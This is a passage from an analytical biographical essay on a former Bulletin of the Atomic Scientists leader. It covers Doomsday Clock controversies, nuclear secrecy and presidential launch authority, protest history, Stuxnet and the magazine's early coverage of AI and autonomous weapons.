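Measuring the two dangers on one clock is a harder problem, because a nuclear war would begin at a definite moment, while climate change gets worse over decades and has no obvious point that corresponds to midnight. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock*, which appeared the day after the 2015 announcement, made this point and quoted Stephen Schwartz, a former publisher of the Bulletin, who thought that settings from before and after 2007 could no longer be compared. The clock had last stood at three minutes to midnight in the mid-1980s, when there were about 60,000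 nuclear weapons. By Benedict's count, there were about 16,300 in 2015.

Benedict's later explanation supports Schwartz. She told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that stalled disarmament and inaction on climate change had together brought the hand to three minutes to midnight. If it took both, the setting did not mean that nuclear war was as likely as in 1984.

Rachel Bronson, who succeeded Benedict, defended the decision to include climate change in an essay for the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies (2023). She accepted that nuclear and climate threats work on different timescales, and that the addition remained one of the Bulletin's most controversial decisions. But she thought the Clock should show one thing, whether humanity is in more danger than before, and that by the 21st century nobody could judge this without considering the climate. This is a good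 reason for including climate change, but it does not make the Clock's later settings comparable with the earlier ones.

Other critics doubted the Clock's value as a measure of any risk. In *Fear and Time*, a 2015 essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Boisvert objected that it reduces complicated choices to one scale of danger. Nuclear power, for example, may slow global warming but also make it easier for countries to build weapons. A single setting cannot show that a policy reduces one danger and increases another. The Bulletin can explain such conflicts in the statement it publishes with each setting, but far more people see the setting than read the statement.

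Johnson, who ran Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, admired the people who set the Clock but had a different worry about it. In *Tick Tock Goes the Doomsday Clock* (2019), he wrote that moving the hand back and forth could make people believe that some distance from midnight was safe, when no level of nuclear risk was acceptable.

Benedict never claimed that the settings were exact. She told Goodman that there was no formula, and that the decision rested on "the wisdom of an extraordinarily smart crowd". She also compared the board to doctors who consider a patient's symptoms and give a prognosis. The comparison to doctors is more accurate. A crowd tends to be wise when its members make separate estimates and their errors cancel out, but the board talks until it reaches a common view, so its members can persuade one another into the same mistake. However, doctors can check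 their forecasts against what happens to other patients, which the board cannot do because it is assessing only one planet.

Benedict told Mecklin that people make fun of the Doomsday Clock, "but they pay attention to it, and that's the main thing". More than 2,000 media outlets covered the 2015 Clock announcement, her last at the Bulletin.

### Artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

Once the Bulletin had accepted climate change as a subject, it could add other technologies more easily. By 2011 it covered three areas: nuclear issues, climate change and biosecurity. The third later became "disruptive technologies", which was broad enough to include artificial intelligence.

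Mecklin and Benedict both say that he was mainly responsible for the work on AI. In about 2006 he had attended evening talks at a research institute that worked on advanced AI projects, and they convinced him that the technology would be enormously important. Benedict remembers AI as one of the first subjects he raised at the Bulletin. She agreed that it mattered, but told him, "you really took it on". Early in 2015, just before she retired, she said the Bulletin was "starting to focus on" AI. She mentioned the concerns of Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk about machines more intelligent than people, but seemed more worried about synthetic biology.

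By then the magazine had published several articles on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In *Stopping killer robots*, Gubrud (2014) argued for banning them. He thought their military usefulness would tempt the major powers into an arms race, and that governments would consider a ban only under heavy public pressure. In his view, the law of war already implied strict limits on these weapons because it depends on human control and responsibility.

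In *From nuclear bombs to killer robots*, Hansen (2014) argued that there was a rare chance to ban autonomous weapons before anyone used them. The United States first used both nuclear weapons and armed drones during crises, when few people wanted to restrain it, and the public then became used to them. No such emergency called for autonomous weapons in 2014. The chance was less rare than she suggested, since governments had agreed in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before armies adopted them, but that precedent supports her argument by showing that an early ban is possible.

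These were the authors' opinions, not Benedict's. She ran the magazine that published them and appointed an editor who wanted to pursue the subject. The Bulletin has since begun a year-long project on AI, including investigative reporting, with money from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced technology.

### After Benedict

Benedict retired in February 2015. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) named Rachel Bronson, a political scientist from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, as her successor. Bronson led the Bulletin until 2025, when Alexandra Bell, a nuclear policy expert, took over.

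Most of the growth in readers came after Benedict left. The website had about 42,000 visits a month in 2013, five years after the print edition ended, and 236,000 by the time of the Columbia Journalism Review's profile. In December 2025, Mecklin said it had roughly 600,000 readers a month, 15 or 20 times as many as when he arrived. About half live outside the United States, and about half are under 35. Cranston and Benedict had hoped for this kind of audience, and Mecklin credits it mostly to the decision to go digital. But the website attracted few people in its early years, and Bronson, Mecklin and their larger staff made it popular.

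In January 2026 the Science and Security Board set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. It blamed increasingly aggressive major powers, the collapse of international agreements and complacent leaders. Benedict influenced how the Clock is set by creating the board and persuading the Bulletin to count climate change among the dangers.

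## Teaching, advising and public argument, 2011–2026

Since she stopped running the Bulletin, Benedict has advised the magazine, lectured at the Harris School and been a judge for 100&Change, the MacArthur competition for a single grant of $100 million. The Women's Media Center also lists her as a senior fellow at the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute. She joined the board of the Ploughshares Fund in 2012, while she still ran the Bulletin. She told Schwartz that she liked the idea of a foundation devoted to nuclear disarmament, which had been one subject among many at MacArthur.

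When Mecklin interviewed Benedict in December 2025, he introduced her as the Bulletin's senior adviser, and she mentioned that she teaches at a university. Her other roles may have ended. She was still on the Ploughshares board in 2019, and the profiles that mention the fellowship and the judging are undated.

At Chicago she has taught a yearly course on nuclear weapons. On the first day she tells students that the truth will set them free, but that "first of all, it will make you miserable". She told Schwartz that her students know the weapons from video games and have rarely thought about what one would do to people.

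### The democratic deficit

In most of her public writing since 2011, Benedict argues that a government is legitimate only if its citizens can take an informed part in its decisions. She says they cannot do so in nuclear policy, because officials keep the facts secret and the president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. She calls this lack of public information and influence a "democratic deficit". She also argues that citizens could change nuclear policy by protesting, as they have before.

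Benedict's public argument began in her Bulletin columns, including *The Road Not Taken*, which asked whether the Fukushima accident might lead to more openness about nuclear technology (Benedict, 2011). That November she responded to a New York Times editorial calling for all Americans to help reassess nuclear weapons. She thought this would require an end to secrecy about nuclear forces and an honest account of what the bombs do. Officials and experts would also have to accept that ordinary people can know enough to decide. She wrote that past treaties had made the world safer, but governments still treated the weapons as bargaining chips. To make the reductions permanent, people would need new habits of thought, which she called a "democratic theory of disarmament".

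A year later, her column *Democracy and the bomb*, which Foreign Policy In Focus quotes at length, used the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea of guardianship to explain why it mattered that nuclear weapons had hardly come up in the 2012 election. Guardianship is rule by a small minority who are supposedly the only people qualified to govern, as in Plato's *Republic*. Dahl accepted that voters can delegate difficult decisions to experts, but he thought they give up control if they don't know enough to set the terms. Benedict concluded that Americans live under guardianship where nuclear weapons are concerned.

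Foreign Policy In Focus had a reservation about Dahl because he seemed to think society should adjust to nuclear weapons instead of getting rid of them. Benedict wanted both more democracy and disarmament, and expected the first to lead to the second.

She later put more emphasis on the president. She agreed with the Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry's argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that Americans live in such a monarchy. In a 2016 essay for the Ploughshares Fund, she traced the president's power to the Cold War. Each side kept missiles ready to launch before the other's could land, which left no time for Congress to declare war. This, she wrote, turned a democratically elected president into an authoritarian leader. Secrecy was meant to confuse the Soviet Union, but she thought Soviet officials ended up knowing more about American nuclear forces than Americans did.

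Her 2019 essay is the fullest version of the argument. In it, Benedict makes six proposals:

1. Congress should reclaim the decision on whether and how the country uses nuclear weapons.
2. The government should publish more about the weapons, including their numbers, their launch readiness and its plans for war.
3. Universities, news organisations and civic groups should support independent experts and former officials who speak out, such as Perry and the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg.
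4. Candidates should have to discuss nuclear weapons in every election, including those for city and state offices.
5. Schools and colleges should require courses on the subject, and museums and arts festivals should reinforce them.
6. Americans should work with citizens of other countries, especially those with nuclear weapons.

The essay mistakenly places Congress's power to declare war in Article II of the Constitution. That power is in Article I, as she had written in 2016. Article II makes the president commander in chief, and defenders of sole authority rely on it.

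Two bills would carry out part of the first proposal. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2016, and again in 2017, that would forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith proposed ruling out first use altogether. Markey and Lieu have since reintroduced their bill, but neither bill has become law. Eighty years after Hiroshima, the president still had sole authority to use nuclear weapons, according to Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*.

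### Did protest work?

Benedict bases her argument that citizens can change nuclear policy mainly on two campaigns. In the 1950s doctors found strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests, in babies' teeth. Women Strike for Peace, a network of some 50,000 women, began protesting in 1961, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963. In June 1982 almost a million people demonstrated in New York against the arms race. Surveys found that 71% of Americans wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution 278 to 149.

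Protest was not the only cause of either result. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments into seeking an agreement, and they kept testing underground after the treaty. The freeze resolution was not binding, and President Reagan kept building new missiles. In 2011 Benedict credited protest with spurring leaders to end the Cold War, which gives too little weight to Gorbachev and the failing Soviet economy. She was more careful in Chicago Policy Review's *'All Countries Have a Stake'*, an interview from 2017 or later, where she said protest "helped" bring about the test ban.

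Her own career also offers a counterexample. Nunn-Lugar owed more to experts and senators talking in private than to any public campaign.

### Speed, secrecy and deterrence

A president who learns of an attack has no time to consult Congress. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the president has five minutes to decide, according to a review of Garry Wills's book *Bomb Power* (Carnegie Endowment, 2010).

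Both bills avoid this difficulty because they restrict only first use. A president considering a first strike will usually have time to ask Congress, except perhaps when an enemy seems about to attack. But the bills would not help if a false alarm convinced the president that missiles were already on their way. To address that danger, Benedict's 2016 essay proposed keeping the weapons at much lower readiness, if necessary by taking warheads off missiles. This was the first of her four proposals that year, but it is not on the 2019 list.

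The remedy is plausible because the United States could still retaliate from submarines if an attack destroyed its land-based missiles. The main risk is that two countries in a crisis might race to put their warheads back, and the first to finish would be tempted to strike.

Sole authority was also meant to stop military officers from using nuclear weapons too readily, according to the London Review of Books' *The President and the Bomb*, a purpose Benedict rarely discusses. Her proposal would preserve that protection, because Congress is also a civilian body. A harder problem is a president whose judgement fails. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. Even *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, which opposes new limits, acknowledges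 that procedures exist to verify an order but few rules ensure that it is justified.

Benedict's case for openness is strongest on numbers and costs. The State and Defense Departments published figures for the American arsenal in 2015 and 2016, and a country that wants to deter others needs them to know roughly what it has. Her case is weaker on war plans. In 2016 she wanted the government to disclose potential targets and the likely effects of hitting them, so that voters would know what was at stake, but an enemy could also use a detailed list to decide what to move or protect. The government could publish the effects of typical attacks without naming the targets, much as the Bulletin's founders wrote about what the bomb did but were wary of explaining how to build one.

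The Carnegie Endowment doubted that nuclear weapons were the root of the problem. It pointed out that recent presidents had used secrecy and executive power in much the same way to fight terrorism, and asked whether Congress would become more responsible if nuclear weapons disappeared. Benedict's own evidence supports this doubt. She notes that Congress has not declared war since the Second World War, despite the wars in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Congress did pass resolutions authorising force in the last three, but the flight time of a missile did not prevent a debate in any of the four. Giving Congress the final say on nuclear weapons would not ensure that it exercised that power.

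The researcher Sterre van Buuren distinguishes limits on democracy that governments could remove from those that come with the weapons. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, she argues that secrecy and the exclusion of the public follow from assumptions about nuclear strategy. These assumptions are logical responses to very destructive weapons and great uncertainty, but governments could make different ones. Speed, however, comes with the weapons. A few people can start a nuclear war and nobody can reverse a launch, so voters cannot correct the decision afterwards.

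If van Buuren is right, Benedict's proposals could reduce the democratic deficit but not eliminate it. Van Buuren adds that the weapons' global reach creates another lasting problem. Benedict has similarly argued that even a small nuclear war between India and Pakistan would probably block sunlight and cause famine around the world. Most of the people who would go hungry have no vote in either country. In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, a shorter article for general readers, van Buuren still urges citizens to demand more accountability.

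Benedict would like to end nuclear deterrence. She told Schwartz that people must stop believing nuclear weapons can be used for deterrence, because nobody would survive if it failed. She also argues that a country needs nuclear weapons only to deter others that have them, so no country would need them if they were all eliminated. This argument leaves out American threats to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on an ally. It also does not explain how to get from nine nuclear-armed countries to none, when each may fear being the first to disarm.

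She proposes making nuclear weapons illegitimate, as happened with chemical weapons and landmines. She has high hopes for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt. But no nuclear-armed country has joined it, whereas the United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons, both joined the treaty banning them.

In Chicago Policy Review's *A Nuclear World with Nuclear Problems* (2013), she gave more practical reasons why nuclear weapons survive. Laboratories and congressional districts depend on the jobs, the weapons bring prestige, and any leader who wanted to give them up would be accused of endangering the country. She also thought worrying about Iran and North Korea let Americans avoid a harder question about their own arsenal.

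### What the public might choose

In 2016 Benedict predicted that nuclear weapons would probably play a much smaller role in American policy once the public fully understood the consequences of nuclear war. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found evidence against this in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They asked Americans to imagine a war in which the United States could either invade Iran, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 60% approved of the bombing, and raising the number of Iranian civilians it would kill from 100,000 to 2 million made little difference.

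The respondents knew the death toll, so ignorance of it cannot explain their answers. But they were answering a questionnaire about a hypothetical war, without hearing opposing arguments or talking to anyone. Benedict wants people to learn about the subject over years. Dahl proposed something closer to this, assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who would study an issue at length. Such assemblies might reach quite different conclusions from those of the survey respondents.

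The experiment weakens the link between her two aims, recovering democracy and reducing the role of nuclear weapons. In a war that was going badly, a better-represented public might push a reluctant president to use the bomb. The experiment does not refute her claim that citizens have a right to decide, and she called a smaller role for nuclear weapons only the "likely" result of public control, while the recovery of democracy was the "certain" one.

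### Stuxnet and the first atomic bombs

In June 2012 Benedict wrote in the Bulletin that the parallels between Stuxnet and the invention and first use of atomic bombs were "eerie". Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It damaged almost a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010, according to Stephan in *Now We Know*. On 1 June 2012 the New York Times reported that the United States was behind it. The Times report had already made the comparison with atomic bombs, in a passage quoted by Langner, a security firm that had analysed the worm.

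Fox News summarised her column. One parallel between the atomic bomb and cyberweapons was the race to develop them first. The Manhattan Project's scientists had feared a German bomb, and by 2012 many governments were spending more on cyberattacks. But the United States made Stuxnet to slow down Iran's nuclear programme, not to beat Iran to the same weapon.

Benedict also saw political leaders again urging scientists to invent weapons whose consequences they did not understand. Stuxnet gives this view some support, because it spread to more than 60,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. But K=1 Project's *Cyber-warfare slows down Iran's nuclear program* explains that its makers designed it specifically to attack Iranian centrifuges. Unlike radioactive fallout, it was therefore selective and did little harm to most of the machines it reached.

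Her third parallel was that scientists had warned of the dangers and governments had gone ahead anyway. The Franck Report, written by scientists who worked on the bomb, warned of the dangers before anyone used the bomb. The experts who analysed Stuxnet were outsiders who discovered it after its release. They could also help people protect their computers, whereas the atomic scientists knew of no defence against the bomb.

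The strongest parallel between Stuxnet and the atomic bomb is the lack of public discussion. In one respect Stuxnet was more secret, since President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima within a day, while the US government has never officially admitted making the worm.

The comparison between Stuxnet and the atomic bomb fails most badly on scale. The two atomic bombs killed over 200,000 people, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone. Benedict predicted that "a new age of mass destruction" would begin with an attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but no cyberattack since has come close to justifying the phrase. Her worry about the precedent was better founded. Stephan thought Americans could hardly complain if someone attacked their computers the same way, and other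 countries can study and copy a worm's code far more easily than they can make plutonium.

### Artificial intelligence and secrecy

Benedict does not appear to have written a column about robots or autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Hansen wrote the appeals for a ban that the Bulletin published while she was in charge. In the December 2025 interview, she praised Mecklin's early interest in AI but said little about the technology itself.

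She mentioned AI again when she complained about how little young people know about nuclear weapons. Part of the reason, she said, is that nuclear weapons are state secrets, while AI and climate change are not. Anyone can try an AI system and form an opinion of it, but companies keep much of how they build their best systems secret. Governments also classify military uses, so someone who asks how an autonomous weapon chooses its targets may get the same answer that weapons experts once gave Benedict.

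Secrecy also explains less of the public's ignorance about nuclear weapons than she suggests. Her example was that young people cannot say how many there are, but the Bulletin has published estimates in its Nuclear Notebook since 1987, and Mecklin told her that each of the Notebook's new video versions gets 80,000 to 100,000 views. She gave a better explanation in 2013, when she said that many people thought the danger had ended with the Cold War. She would now like every American high school and college to teach material from the Bulletin, which would not require the government to declassify anything.
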